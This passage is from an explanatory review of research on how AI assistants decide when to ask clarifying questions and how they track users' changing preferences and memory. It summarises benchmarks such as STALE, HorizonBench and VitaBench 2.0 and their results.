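| Short or detailed | 10% | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Short, detailed, or short with an offer | 0% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Short, detailed, or short with an offer | 10% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

If the penalty for asking is 0.15, the assistant should ask in the first three cases. In the fourth, it should send the short answer with the offer.

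These figures cover only one reply. If Nadia is going to ask five more questions of the same kind, answering the model's clarifying question once improves those replies too. The benefit to later replies shrinks as her preference becomes more likely to have changed.

Whether to ask depends on the stakes as well as the uncertainty. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses the same idea to explain why people ask for clarification when their best available action risks a much worse result than they could achieve if they knew everything. For example, a cook who has never met the guests should ask about peanut allergies, even though most people have none.

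### When to act, ask or relax a constraint

A question is useless if every possible answer leads to the same reply. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models account for this. Suppose a group is choosing an apartment and one member has not said which of two apartments she prefers. If the same apartment is best for the group either way, the assistant should act. If the best choice depends on her answer, it should ask. If no apartment meets both the budget and the commuting limit, learning more about tastes cannot help, so the assistant should propose the smallest permitted change to the limits.

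The researchers generated 4,320 such tasks about apartments, meetings, the allocation of objects and matching, and used exact solvers to determine the right decisions. Half of the tasks called for action, and the rest needed a question or a relaxed constraint. GPT-6-Astra made the wrong decision on 14% of the first group and under 1% of the second, and Claude-5-Sonnet on 22% and 4%. Both models mostly erred by asking a question or relaxing a constraint when they could have acted, the opposite of the early guessing in Laban's conversations.

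The prompts may explain some of this contrast. The newer test offered asking as one of the possible responses, whereas Laban's team gave the models no hint that a request might be incomplete. Wording also mattered within the newer test. On a related set of paired tasks, GPT-6-Astra made both decisions correctly in 77% of pairs, and in 98% when the prompt spelled out what each type of response had to contain. A model's readiness to ask therefore depends partly on the prompt, so a single benchmark can't measure it.

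Choosing which question to ask is a separate problem. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose et al.) describes CAPE, a system that picks the question whose answer should reveal most about the user's preferences as a whole. CAPE bases this choice on patterns it has learned from other people. If a user strongly rejects a conversational tone, it next asks about formal definitions, but if the user welcomes that tone, it asks about humour.

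The researchers tested CAPE on simulated users with written profiles, who wanted different kinds of answers to medical, mathematical, commonsense and social questions. CAPE asked each user five questions and predicted the rest of the profile. GPT-4.1 then wrote a reply from that prediction and graded how well the reply matched the true profile. On a scale where a generic reply scores 0 and a reply written from the full profile scores 100, CAPE's average score ranged from 77 to 87 across the four subjects. The average for a language model trained by trial and error to ask questions ranged from 55 to 76.

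Replies written for the average user, with no questions, scored 72 to 82, so CAPE's five questions added four to six points, or about one point each. If the effort of answering a question outweighs 1% of the benefit of a fully personalised reply, the question is not worth asking on average. CAPE always asked five questions in these tests, whether or not each was worth the user's effort. Asking can also produce a reply that matches the user's preferences less well than a generic one. This happened in 29% of leading models' attempts to elicit preferences in earlier work that Bose and colleagues cite.

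### What questions cost the user

Many people dislike being asked questions when they want an answer. Liu and colleagues object to clarifying questions for this reason, arguing that users typically expect an immediate, provisional reply. The same dislike limits how much bidders can be asked in an auction.

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) build this dislike into a mathematical model in *When to Ask a Question*. Each user has several yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, but differs from their group on each preference with probability p. Each correct guess adds one point. Each question reveals one preference but subtracts one point for the burden on the user. With ten preferences, two equal groups and p = 0.1, asking no questions scores 5 points on average, and asking one scores 7.4. With p = 0.4, asking one scores only 4.7, because the answer reveals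 too little about the other nine preferences.

The policy that is best on average can serve a minority very badly. Suppose nine users in ten belong to the same group, again with ten preferences and p = 0.1. The assistant then does best by asking nothing and assuming everyone shares the majority's tastes. Users in the larger group get nine in ten of their preferences satisfied, while users in the smaller group get one in ten.

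Park and colleagues also tested the idea on 5,000 real people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They set the penalty for each question at 0.3 times the value of a correct guess. For the average user, the benefit of asking one or two questions was smaller than the penalty, and asking four was best. When they gave more weight to the users who fared worst, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten.

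That test used real preferences but assumed how much of a burden each question places on the user, and other proposals also use convenient substitutes for that burden. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) bases it on length, with no penalty up to a word limit and then a penalty that rises until the message is twice that long. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person, so a question about one task uses attention that another may need. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) adds that the burden of an interruption depends on when it comes. The right number of questions depends on how much Nadia minds being asked between two meetings, which a word count cannot capture.

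An assistant can often save the user effort by answering first. It can send Nadia the three-line version and mention that it assumed she was short of time, so she has to reply only if the guess was wrong. This works only if the model abandons its first answer when she corrects it, which the models in Laban's conversations often failed to do.

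## Telling a changed preference from an exception

When a user corrects the assistant, her reason usually doesn't change how the current reply should be fixed, but it does affect what the assistant should remember afterwards.

Suppose Nadia's statistics course is still running in July. She asks whether a new supplier's error rate is really lower and adds that she wants just the answer, in three lines. She may have permanently switched to preferring short answers now that she runs the department. She may want short answers at work but still want every step for her course. Or she may want a short answer only this time because her next meeting starts in two minutes.

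The assistant should send three lines in all of these cases, but each calls for a different update:

| What the remark meant | What to store | Next work question | Next coursework question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting change | Short answers from July, every step before that | Short | Short |
| Depends on context | Short at work, every step for the course | Short | Every step |
| One-off | Nothing, or a note that expires that day | Every step | Every step |

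In the earlier notation, a lasting change alters the user's state, u_t. When a preference depends on context, u_t stays the same and only the context, x, differs between office and course. A one-off also comes from the context, but from one that is unlikely to return. Mistaking a one-off for a lasting change causes estimation drift, while an assistant that makes the opposite mistake goes back to sending two pages.

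The remark fits all three readings, so the assistant has to start from how common each one is and wait for evidence that distinguishes them. The starting percentages in the table below are invented. If a reading is correct, Nadia has a 90% chance of making the request it predicts and a 10% chance of making the opposite request.

| | Lasting change | Depends on context | One-off |
|---|---|---|---|
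| After the remark | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| After a second request for brevity at work | 36% | 54% | 10% |
| After a request for every step in a coursework problem | 6% | 79% | 15% |

The second work request counts against a one-off but cannot separate a change from a dependence on context. Only the coursework request does that.

### Preferences that depend on context

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee et al., 2025) contains 756 histories of simulated users whose preferences depend on a person, place, tool or activity. One user, a researcher, wants a paper to focus on classical methods when working with Dr. Chen and to embrace computational methods when working with Dr. Park. Language models, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, created the users and simulated the sessions, and people checked that each preference could be inferred.

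Each history contains eight earlier sessions. In each session, the user names the context, asks for help, and criticises the replies until one satisfies the preference. The criticism hints at the preference without stating it. The tested model then sees a new request and must say which preference applies. In a third of the histories, no preferences conflict. In another third, the user has the opposite preference in a different context. In the rest, the user previously had the opposite preference in the same context.

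GPT-4o split each true preference and each model's answer into short checklists and compared them. Precision is the share of the model's items that match the true preference, and recall is the share of the true items that the model found. Of the ten models tested, all from early 2025 or before, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest on both, with 49.1% precision and 64.6% recall.

Eight of the ten models scored highest on the histories in which the preference had changed. GPT-4o scored 48% on those and 38% on histories with contrasting contexts, on a measure that combines precision and recall. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards recent sessions, since a changed preference appears late in the history. A model with that bias would treat Nadia's July remark as a lasting change even if she meant it as an exception.

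Finding the right context was a large part of the difficulty. When the models were given only the sessions that shared the current preference, their combined scores rose by 18 to 30 points. The researchers read 50 of the worst answers from each of two models. DeepSeek-R1 had taken the preference from the wrong context in 86% of them. Llama 3.1 405B did so in 40%, and in another 50% it relied on the request itself or on common sense instead of the history. Summarising each session first helped weaker models, mostly by raising recall, so they extracted more preferences but were not much better at identifying which one applied.

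Models that inferred preferences better also tended to write replies that satisfied those preferences better, with a correlation of 0.764 across the ten models' average scores. With only ten models, that estimate is imprecise, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.94. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was best at inferring preferences, but DeepSeek-R1's replies satisfied them best. Another of Kim's experiments gives stronger evidence that poor inference made replies less satisfying. When the models received the correct preference, the score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies rose from 5.8 to 9.4 out of 10, and nine of the ten models scored above 8.6.

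In *CUPID*, the user always names the context. *Beyond Static Profiles* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also tests models when the user leaves it out. Its dataset, S2Pref, has 10,000 simulated people, each with five stable preferences that hold everywhere and five situational ones that reverse between settings. Lin Wei, for example, likes adventurous outings with friends and safer ones with family. The model reads conversations in which these people reveal their preferences to friends, relatives or colleagues, and then answers a question.

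When the question named the situation, GLM-4.6 scored highest of five large models, at 4.18 out of 5. Adding conversations about the person's other situational preferences lowered its score only to 4.13, but lowered the score of the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B from 4.11 to 3.85. When the question was vague, the ideal reply was to ask which situation the user meant. GLM-4.6 did so 12% of the time without the added conversations and 7% with them, and no other model exceeded 4%. In 69% to 87% of replies, the models picked one of the two preferences without saying they had assumed anything.

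GLM-4.6 may lead partly because it also wrote the conversations and graded the replies. A second judge's grades were within one point of GLM-4.6's at least 90% of the time, but on vague questions the grades for asking and for stating an assumption differ by only one point.

In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a model follows a user's habit despite an exception she has stated. The user plays basketball every week but prefers quiet historic sites when tired. She says that she is "wiped out" after a hard week at her clinic and asks how to answer an invitation to play. DeepSeek-V3.2 told her to go and called the hard week "extra fuel for the court". Training models to follow preferences more closely may not prevent this. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models hold back stored preferences that would be out of place in messages to third parties. The models that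 followed preferences most faithfully also over-applied them most.

### Changes that the user never announces

*STALE*, by Chao and colleagues, tests whether a model detects that a later remark has made an earlier one outdated when the user never says so. For example, a user says he enjoys cycling to work every day. Months later he mentions that he broke his leg playing basketball. He never says he has stopped cycling, but the assistant should no longer plan his commute around a bicycle.

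The benchmark has 200 direct conflicts and 200 knock-on conflicts. In a direct conflict, both remarks are about the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In a knock-on conflict, the new remark is about something else, and the model has to infer how it affects the earlier one, as with the leg and the bicycle.

Language models wrote the 400 scenarios, and members of the research team reviewed and edited them. The right answer is therefore the change in the script. Each pair of remarks sits among 50 sessions, about 150,000 tokens in all, and the researchers filtered out other sessions that might bear on the same fact. They then asked three kinds of question:

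- A plain question asks whether the old state still holds: does the user still commute by bike?
- A loaded question takes the old state for granted: since the user rides every day, can you create a maintenance plan?
- An everyday request mentions neither state but depends on the new one: can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded the replies. It agreed with people on 95.8% of a sample of 240, and most of its errors were too strict. The models date from early 2026 or before:

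| | Direct: plain | Direct: loaded | Direct: everyday | Knock-on: plain | Knock-on: loaded | Knock-on: everyday | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 30% | 71% | 69% | 14% | 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% | 4% | 39% | 42% | 3.5% | 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 2% | 29% | 9% | 2% | 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 0% | 11% | 9.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5% | 1% | 23.5% | 21.5% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 17.8% |
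| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91% | 78% | 32% | 89% | 75% | 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the models without a memory system. On direct conflicts, it recognised 92% of the changes when asked outright, but corrected only 30% of the loaded questions. It could evidently identify most of the changes, but it usually accepted questions that ignored them.

Agreeing with a loaded question is more clearly an error when the question is about a fact than when it is about a preference. In *STALE*, someone other than the user asks the loaded questions, and preferences and values are only one of ten subject areas. If Nadia herself wrote that she likes to see every step, that would be new evidence that she still does, and the assistant should usually believe her.

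The cycling example also shows that a plan can become outdated without the user's preference changing. The leg will heal, and the user may like cycling as much as ever, so the model should suspend the cycling plans and keep the preference. Chao and colleagues asked their questions while the new situation still applied, so *STALE* does not test whether a model considers cycling again after the leg heals.

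Some knock-on conflicts require a bold inference. In one, a user who had got used to life in Portland later finds that dry heat has driven a bark scorpion indoors and into a boot, and the model should infer that the user no longer lives in Portland. The user might instead be on a long trip, so a cautious model would express uncertainty. The grading instructions accept an answer that the earlier information may be out of date.

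### Why memory systems kept the old entry

Chao and colleagues tested five existing memory systems, and four scored below 10% overall. They examined the best one, LightMem, to find out where it failed.

LightMem gave most of its wrong replies after retrieving the new evidence. That evidence was among the 20 entries it retrieved for 77.5% of plain and loaded questions and 67.8% of everyday requests. In those cases, the reply was still wrong for 56% of the plain questions, 99% of the loaded ones and 79% of the everyday requests.

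The problem began when LightMem stored the new remark. It looked up the three most similar existing entries, which included the old evidence in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those old entries for an update. LightMem therefore marked the outdated entry in about 2% of all cases. In the rest, the old and new entries both stayed in the store with nothing to show which was current.

The entry that better matched the wording of the question then had the advantage. For example, one user had moved from Seattle to Austin. When asked where the user lived, the system correctly answered Austin. But when a request for neighbourhood resources was worded as if the user still lived in Seattle, the system ranked the old Seattle entry first and the best Austin entry tenth, and gave advice about Seattle.

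Better retrieval alone would not fix this. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), Fan, Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash all the evidence it needed to answer 306 questions about earlier sessions. It answered 36 wrongly, and judges from two model families agreed that 16 of those answers used an outdated or incomplete version of the facts.

Chao and colleagues also measured attention inside two Qwen models that read the whole history. The models showed more attention from the question to the sessions with the old and new remarks than to neighbouring sessions. There was little extra attention from the new session to the old one, so there was no clear sign that the models had reconciled the two remarks before the question arrived. When the models answered correctly, relatively more of the attention from the question tended to go to the new session, especially in the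 middle layers.

As with the attention results from PrefEval, this is only a correlation. A model that has recognised the change for some other reason might also attend more to the session that describes it. To test whether attention affects the answers, researchers would have to alter it and compare the results. The samples were also small, with at most 20 cases in each group.

### How CUPMem judges old entries

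Chao and colleagues built a prototype memory system, CUPMem, that decides which old entries still hold when new evidence arrives, before anyone asks a question. With the broken leg, it would work like this:

1. After the session, a model picks out remarks about the user's present situation and files them under a fixed scheme of ten areas of life. The broken leg goes under health and mobility.
2. The system gathers old entries that the injury might affect. It looks in the same area, in areas that common sense connects with it, and at a limited number of entries from elsewhere. Health can affect routine and transport, so the search reaches the cycling commute.
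3. A model judges each old entry. It can keep the entry, replace it, mark it as stale, or record that the old value is no longer safe to use and the new one is unknown. Stale entries stay on file as history.
4. When a question arrives, the system works out what the question takes for granted and checks it against those marks. It blocks the premise that the user still rides every day, and the model answers from entries that are still active.

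With CUPMem, GPT-4o-mini's overall score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from plain questions, which ask about the old state, and loaded questions, which assume it. Both kinds point the system to the entry it has to check. With CUPMem, GPT-4o-mini still scored only 32% on everyday requests involving direct conflicts and 43% on those involving knock-on conflicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, scored 71% and 55% on the same requests without a memory system.

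CUPMem's designers built the test that produced the 68.0%, and they designed the system around the failures they had found with it. They say they chose the ten areas before testing and did not derive them from the benchmark's topics, but the two lists overlap heavily, with health, routine, location and current goals in both. Every *STALE* scenario also contains a real change, so a system that retired old entries too readily would lose no points. That system would wrongly update Nadia's record whenever her remark was a one-off.

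### When the old entry still holds

In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) offer an explanation for the weak scores on everyday requests. A weekend plan can depend on the user's old home in Seattle without mentioning Seattle, so a checker that looks for outdated claims in the draft finds nothing to correct. When they had GPT-5.5 check drafts this way, it caught the outdated assumption in 88% of replies to plain questions and all replies to loaded ones, but in only 38% of replies to everyday requests.

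Their system, StateAuditor, starts from the memory instead. It lists what has changed about the user, checks the draft against each change, and rewrites the draft if it still relies on the old value. They ran it on all 400 *STALE* scenarios, with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts. On everyday requests, the share of correct replies rose from 63.5% to 80.5% for direct conflicts and from 49.0% to 75.5% for knock-on ones. Because Claude Sonnet 5 is far stronger than GPT-4o-mini, these figures don't show that StateAuditor is better than CUPMem. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, StateAuditor did not improve accuracy.

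Sun and He also used 237 cases in which nothing had changed to measure how often a system wrongly declares something outdated, which *STALE* doesn't test. An earlier version of StateAuditor made this error in 5% to 58% of them, depending on the type of case. The final version did so in at most 5%, and still caught 87.5% of real changes. But it rewrote 80% of the replies that needed no correction, mostly by adding a question for the user. A version without those questions rewrote only 3% and scored about one point lower overall on *STALE*.

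Searching for knock-on effects carries a similar risk. Fan and colleagues included scenarios in which the old value is still right and a system that overreacts to changes would drop it. HorizonBench, by Li and colleagues, isolates the opposite error, keeping an outdated value, by offering that value as an answer. Fan's memory system flags every entry that depends on a changed one. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this flagging lowered the score by 12.5 points on the long conversations in which the old value still held. The overall score was slightly higher without flagging, at 37.3% instead of 36.3%. Fan's scenarios concern research projects, shopping and personal finance, and they state the dependencies outright. Guessing how one of Nadia's preferences affects another would probably produce more false alarms.

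Few tests cover several kinds of conflict at once. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes true updates, false statements that should not overwrite a stable fact, and preferences that hold only under some condition. The six memory systems tested had uneven strengths across these, so a system that scores well on updates may still handle conditional preferences poorly.

Newer designs store more than the latest value. *TransMem* (2026) saves each change as a separate record, which shows how one preference replaced another. *To Memories and Beyond* (2026) describes a profile that gives each item a stability score based on its history, so a long-held habit counts for more than a single mention. The score would help with Nadia's one-off, but it could also make the system slower to recognize a real change, because a new preference starts with a short history.

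Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made this trade-off explicit in *PersonaMem-v3*, where they built user profiles from records of social media use. They treated an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated one as a possible change, and they let interests tied to a trip or a purchase expire. A lasting preference needed support from the equivalent of 20 explicit actions, such as likes, or 100 implicit ones, such as watching a video to the end. A short-term interest needed only three explicit or six implicit actions. They chose these thresholds by trial on their own data, so the profiles reflect those choices as well as the users' tastes.

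That rule suits a feed whose users each produced more than 4,000 events in 30 days. Nadia may ask only a few statistical questions a month, so her assistant cannot wait for 20 repetitions. But she may give a reason, which users can't do through a like or a skipped video. If she says she is about to go into a meeting, the assistant should probably store nothing. If she says she now runs the department, it should expect a lasting change. If she gives no reason, it can send the three lines and ask whether she wants short answers from now on, and whether that includes her course.

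## How preference drift is measured

If Nadia's assistant answers her July question about suppliers in two pages, the reply doesn't show what went wrong. The assistant may have lost her remark about phones and meetings, or it may still have had it available and followed her January request anyway. With a real user, the reply may not even be wrong, because chats don't record when or why a preference changed. The same messages could come from someone who began to prefer short answers in March or in July, or who never did.

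HorizonBench, which Li and colleagues released in April 2026 and revised in November, is the main attempt to solve this problem. The researchers decide what each simulated user wants on every date before they generate the conversations, so they know the current preference behind every question and the event behind every change.

### How HorizonBench works

1. A language model creates a user with a set of linked preferences. A diet, for example, affects the choice of restaurants, which affects plans with friends.
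2. Life events happen to the user over six simulated months. Each event has a 15% chance of changing two to five linked preferences, a rate based on a survey of 160 people. When preferences change, a language model writes the event and the new preferences together.
3. A language model writes the user's conversations from the preferences held on each date. One short conversation mentions the life event without stating the new preferences. Later conversations may or may not express them.
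4. Once a user has not expressed a preference for 30 days, the generator can test it. The tested model reads the history and chooses the most suitable of five replies, each of which fits a different version of the preference. If the user once expressed a version that no longer holds, one of the wrong replies fits that version.

One simulated user, a restaurant owner in Philadelphia, at first likes stories and imagery when she needs emotional support. By November, after several life events, she prefers step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a confidence boost. The correct reply gives her three steps for the next day, while a reply based on her earlier preference tells a story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall at dawn.

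The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 users, with 2,484 on changed preferences and 1,761 on unchanged ones. Each user's history averages 4,300 turns and 163,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3 and Gemini 3 Flash each generated a third of the users. About three quarters of the conversations are emotional support, shared storytelling or romance, so the results may not apply to users who mostly ask for practical help.

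### Scores on changed and unchanged preferences

Li and colleagues use two measures to distinguish a failure to update from general difficulty. The first is the distractor rate, the share of wrong answers in which the model picks the outdated reply. This rate would be 25% if the model spread its errors evenly over the four wrong replies. The second is the gap in accuracy between changed and unchanged preferences.

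| | 25 models |
|---|---|
| Best accuracy (Claude Opus 4.5) | 52.8% |
| Mean accuracy, unchanged preferences | 27.9% |
| Mean accuracy, changed preferences | 25.1% |
| Mean gap, before rounding | 2.7 points |
| Mean distractor rate | 29.2% |

All 25 models had a distractor rate above 25%, and all were less accurate on preferences that had changed than on those that hadn't, but both effects are small. The 95% interval for the accuracy gap is 1.1 to 4.2 points. Models did almost as badly on unchanged preferences, so most of their errors must have a cause other than preference change.

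The 25 models date from early 2026 or earlier. The researchers also tested two newer models on a sample of 200 questions. Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5%.

### Removing the need to search

For those 200 questions, the researchers cut each history down to the conversations that expressed the old preference, the one about the life event, and any that expressed the new preference. This reduced the typical input from 117,000 tokens to 5,300. In a further version, they added one sentence in which the user states the change outright.

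| | GPT-6 Astra: correct | GPT-6 Astra: outdated | Gemini 4 Argon: correct | Gemini 4 Argon: outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| Relevant conversations and the sentence | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

Neither model did better when it no longer had to search for the evidence, but adding a sentence that stated the new preference raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11. In those cases, the models could use the new preference when told it but had not inferred it from the conversations. This is much better evidence of a failure to update than the distractor rate, because it rules out forgetting.

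The result is less clear for Gemini 4 Argon. As a control, the researchers added a sentence in the same place in which the user mentions the life event again and then says something irrelevant, that she has cleared out her inbox. This left GPT-6 Astra's score almost unchanged but raised Gemini 4 Argon's by 4.6 points, nearly half as much as stating the change did. Repeating the event may have made the model more likely to take it into account.

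GPT-6 Astra was wrong about half the time even when it was told how the preference had changed and only had to match the new preference to one of five replies. Some replies may not express their preference clearly enough. When each model read 5,000 replies one at a time and named the preference each reflected, it gave the intended answer for about 82%.

### Retrieval and memory systems

The researchers replaced the full history with either ten turns chosen by retrieval or the ten most recent turns. On changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 52% to between 40% and 43%, and the other four models also lost accuracy. This is consistent with the models being able to use the evidence only after someone spelled it out, in which case better search should not help much.

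The turn that matters may not resemble the question, as with Nadia's remark about phones and meetings. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%. Ten turns out of 4,300 is very few, so a system that retrieved more might lose less.

With the memory system Mem0, GPT-4.1 scored 19.9%, compared with 19.3% with the full history. This is a weak test of Mem0, because GPT-4.1 was already near the 20% expected from guessing. A test with the two newer models is more informative. They read only the relevant conversations, took notes with an instruction to record any changed preference, and answered from the notes, which could include only the changes they had inferred while writing them. GPT-6 Astra scored 21.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 42.0%, both lower than when they answered directly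 from the conversations.

### How much of the error is a failure to update

The distractor rate implies that failures to update are rare. Models answered 74.9% of the questions on changed preferences wrongly, and 29.2% of those wrong answers were outdated, compared with the expected 25%. The excess is about three in every hundred questions (0.749 × 0.042), and it applies only to the 1,492 of 2,484 questions that offered an outdated reply.

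The estimate varies widely with how the researchers constructed the questions:

| Questions | Distractor rate | Excess outdated answers per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29.2% | 3 |
| Written by o3 | 38.2% | 10 |
| Written by o3, preferences reworded to be explicit | 49.7% | 18 |
| Written by o3, preferences reworded to be implicit | 58.8% | 25 |
| Asked within 14 days of the last mention | 47.7% | 17 |
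| Looser filter | 54.3% | 18 |

The rate was only 25.7% on questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% on those written by Gemini 3 Flash, which together make up more than half of the benchmark. Nearly all of the overall excess therefore comes from the 981 questions that o3 wrote. Oddly, the rate rose both when preferences were made more explicit and when they were made less explicit. Li and colleagues suggest that explicit wording makes the old preference more prominent, while implicit wording makes the new one harder to infer. The rewriting itself may also have affected the rate.

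A model can have a low distractor rate and still fail to update correctly. It can recognise that an old preference no longer holds, fail to work out the new one, and choose one of the other wrong replies, which the distractor rate doesn't count. On the questions from Gemini 3 Flash, outdated answers were no more common than chance, but stating the change still added 24 points for GPT-6 Astra and 16 for Gemini 4 Argon. The gain from stating the change includes failures of this kind, so the 11 to 22 points are probably closer to the true size of the problem for these two models than the three in a hundred.

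The distractor rate can also be too high. The 25% reference assumes that a model is equally likely to choose any of the four wrong replies. But the user once expressed the outdated preference, whereas a language model invented the other three as contrasts, and the history may never mention them. A model that favoured anything familiar from the history would choose the outdated reply too often, even if it had inferred nothing about the user. So would a model that found the old remark but failed to notice the later evidence. A fairer set of replies would include a preference that the history mentions but the user never held, such as her brother's.

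### Why some scores fall below chance

Ten of the 25 models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing because of how Li and colleagues filtered the questions. They gave each candidate question to five models without the full history and kept it only if all five answered wrongly. Of the 45,006 candidates, 9.4% passed.

The filter removes questions that a model can answer from the wording of the replies. But it also selects questions whose right answer looks unattractive to anyone who doesn't know the user, so a model that makes little use of the history will do worse than chance. GPT-5 scored 15.4% even on unchanged preferences. Four of the five filter models are also among the 25 tested, which puts them at a disadvantage, but excluding them does not remove either pattern.

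The 52.8% therefore comes from a deliberately hard set of questions. When the researchers kept questions that at least three of the five models had missed, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7%. As with PrefEval, neither figure measures how often models fail in everyday use.

The right answers may also be open to dispute, because a promotion does not make everyone want shorter replies. For 60 questions, the researchers showed three people the old preference and what the user had said about the life event. The majority chose the intended new preference from five options in 86.7% of cases, but the sample was small, so the 95% interval runs from about 76% to 93%. The task was also easier than the models', because the annotators knew which preference was in question and did not have to search a long history.

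Disputed answers don't explain most of the errors. On the 42 questions where all three people chose the intended answer, the 25 models still averaged 29.9%. With the full history, Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2% on these questions and GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3%.

### Agents serving users who change

In HorizonBench, a model chooses a reply, while *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can act on a user's changing preferences by ordering food, booking services or arranging travel. The 56 simulated users have more than 2,000 preferences between them. Between tasks, a user can gain, drop or modify a preference, and the agent sees new conversations and records of orders, searches and reviews. GPT-4.1 plays the user and grades the agent's work against a checklist.

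One user, a teacher, usually orders fruit tea. She says that fruit teas now taste too sweet and that only watermelon is still refreshing, then agrees that the assistant should choose watermelon from now on. This change is easier to detect than Nadia's because the teacher confirms it. Other changes leave no direct sign in the records, for example when preferences related to a pregnancy end with the pregnancy.

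Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 50.3% of tasks on average over four attempts with the full history. It completed 33.7% of tasks on all four attempts. Its average fell to 45.4% when it kept its own notes and to 43.0% with retrieval. The other leading models also lost accuracy with either kind of memory, but many weaker ones gained from keeping notes, perhaps because they handled the full history less well.

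We can't tell from these scores how many failures came from missed preference changes. Even when the researchers supplied the user's true preferences, the Claude models averaged only 51.2% and the DeepSeek models 52.7%. Performance also tended to fall over a user's first ten tasks, but later tasks had both longer histories and more preference changes. Comparing changed and unchanged preferences at the same point in the sequence would help separate these effects.

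### Following recovery after a change

A single score also doesn't show how long a model takes to adapt. *PreCoMem* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a memory system, also called PreCoMem, on a new benchmark, DiMoBench, which measures accuracy throughout a conversation. DiMoBench has five dialogues of 350 turns, each with a different simulated user. The user's attitude to some topic is steady for 200 turns, reverses over the next ten through three or four indirect events, and then stays reversed. One user, Mike, enjoys parties and karaoke at first, but later starts turning down invitations because of work, which never used to stop him.

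GPT-4o wrote the dialogues and 200 questions about each. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the questions, and people reviewed a fifth of them. Regular distractions, such as a hypothetical story that uses the same keywords, test whether a memory system revises a recorded preference too easily.

All the systems were stable before the reversal. Afterwards, PreCoMem dipped and then settled at 84%, while three competitors levelled off at 78% to 80% and Mem0 at 54%. PreCoMem gives each belief about the user a confidence score. It strengthens beliefs that new remarks support, stores ambiguous hints as guesses, and weakens beliefs that new evidence contradicts. When it could not weaken old beliefs, it recovered at about turn 320 instead of turn 250, a delay that an average over all questions would not show.

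Zhong and colleagues also traced where updates failed, pooling results from four benchmarks. PreCoMem handled 89.3% of the necessary updates correctly. In 5.4% of cases, it failed to retrieve the old belief and never corrected it. In another 5.3%, it retrieved the old belief but either did not treat the new remark as a correction or did not weaken the right belief. This analysis distinguishes forgetting from failure to update without relying on wrong answers alone, but it requires a memory that researchers can inspect.

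DiMoBench has 1,000 questions, but they concern only five people, each with one reversal at the same point. PreCoMem's lead of four to six points over the best competitors may not hold for other users, and its designers also built the test. A longer version, with 1,050 turns and three changes per user, also has only five users. On this version, PreCoMem's accuracy fell from 84.3% in the early turns to 82.0% at the end.

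| | HorizonBench | VitaBench 2.0 | DiMoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 360 | 56 | 5 |
| What the model does | Chooses one of five replies | Completes a task with tools | Answers questions about the user |
| How changes appear | Life events, sometimes with later hints | Statements, behaviour or no direct sign | Events and behaviour |
| Best result | 52.8% | 50.3% | 84% after the reversal |
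| Separates failed updates from other errors | Partly | No | Only by inspecting the memory |

The best results are not comparable because the tasks and grading differ. *STALE* also tests changes that users don't announce, but like VitaBench 2.0, it has no matched set of unchanged preferences.

### Measuring estimation drift

All these tests focus on users whose preferences change. To measure estimation drift, researchers need to keep the user's preferences fixed and ask the model about the same preference repeatedly.

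In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on simulated film viewers. Each viewer had one of four types, based on real film ratings, and kept the same type throughout. The models saw 50 of a viewer's ratings, one per turn. At successive turns, the researchers asked which type the viewer was and how the viewer would rate another film. They read off the probability the model gave to each option, and rotated the options to cancel out any bias towards the first one.

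They then compared these probabilities with those from exact Bayesian updating, using the total variation distance:

D_t = ½ Σ_k | p_model(k) − p_Bayes(k) |

The distance is 0 when the two sets of probabilities match and 1 when they do not overlap at all. If the model gives two types 80% and 20%, and the correct update gives them 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.2.

The larger models generally judged the viewer's type better but predicted ratings worse. Llama 70B's average distance from the Bayesian calculation was 0.45 for the type and 0.53 for the predicted rating, compared with 0.61 and 0.28 for Llama 3B. Testing only one of these abilities would have given a misleading picture. Some distance was unavoidable because the Bayesian calculation used the full spread of ratings for each type, while the models were given only averages.

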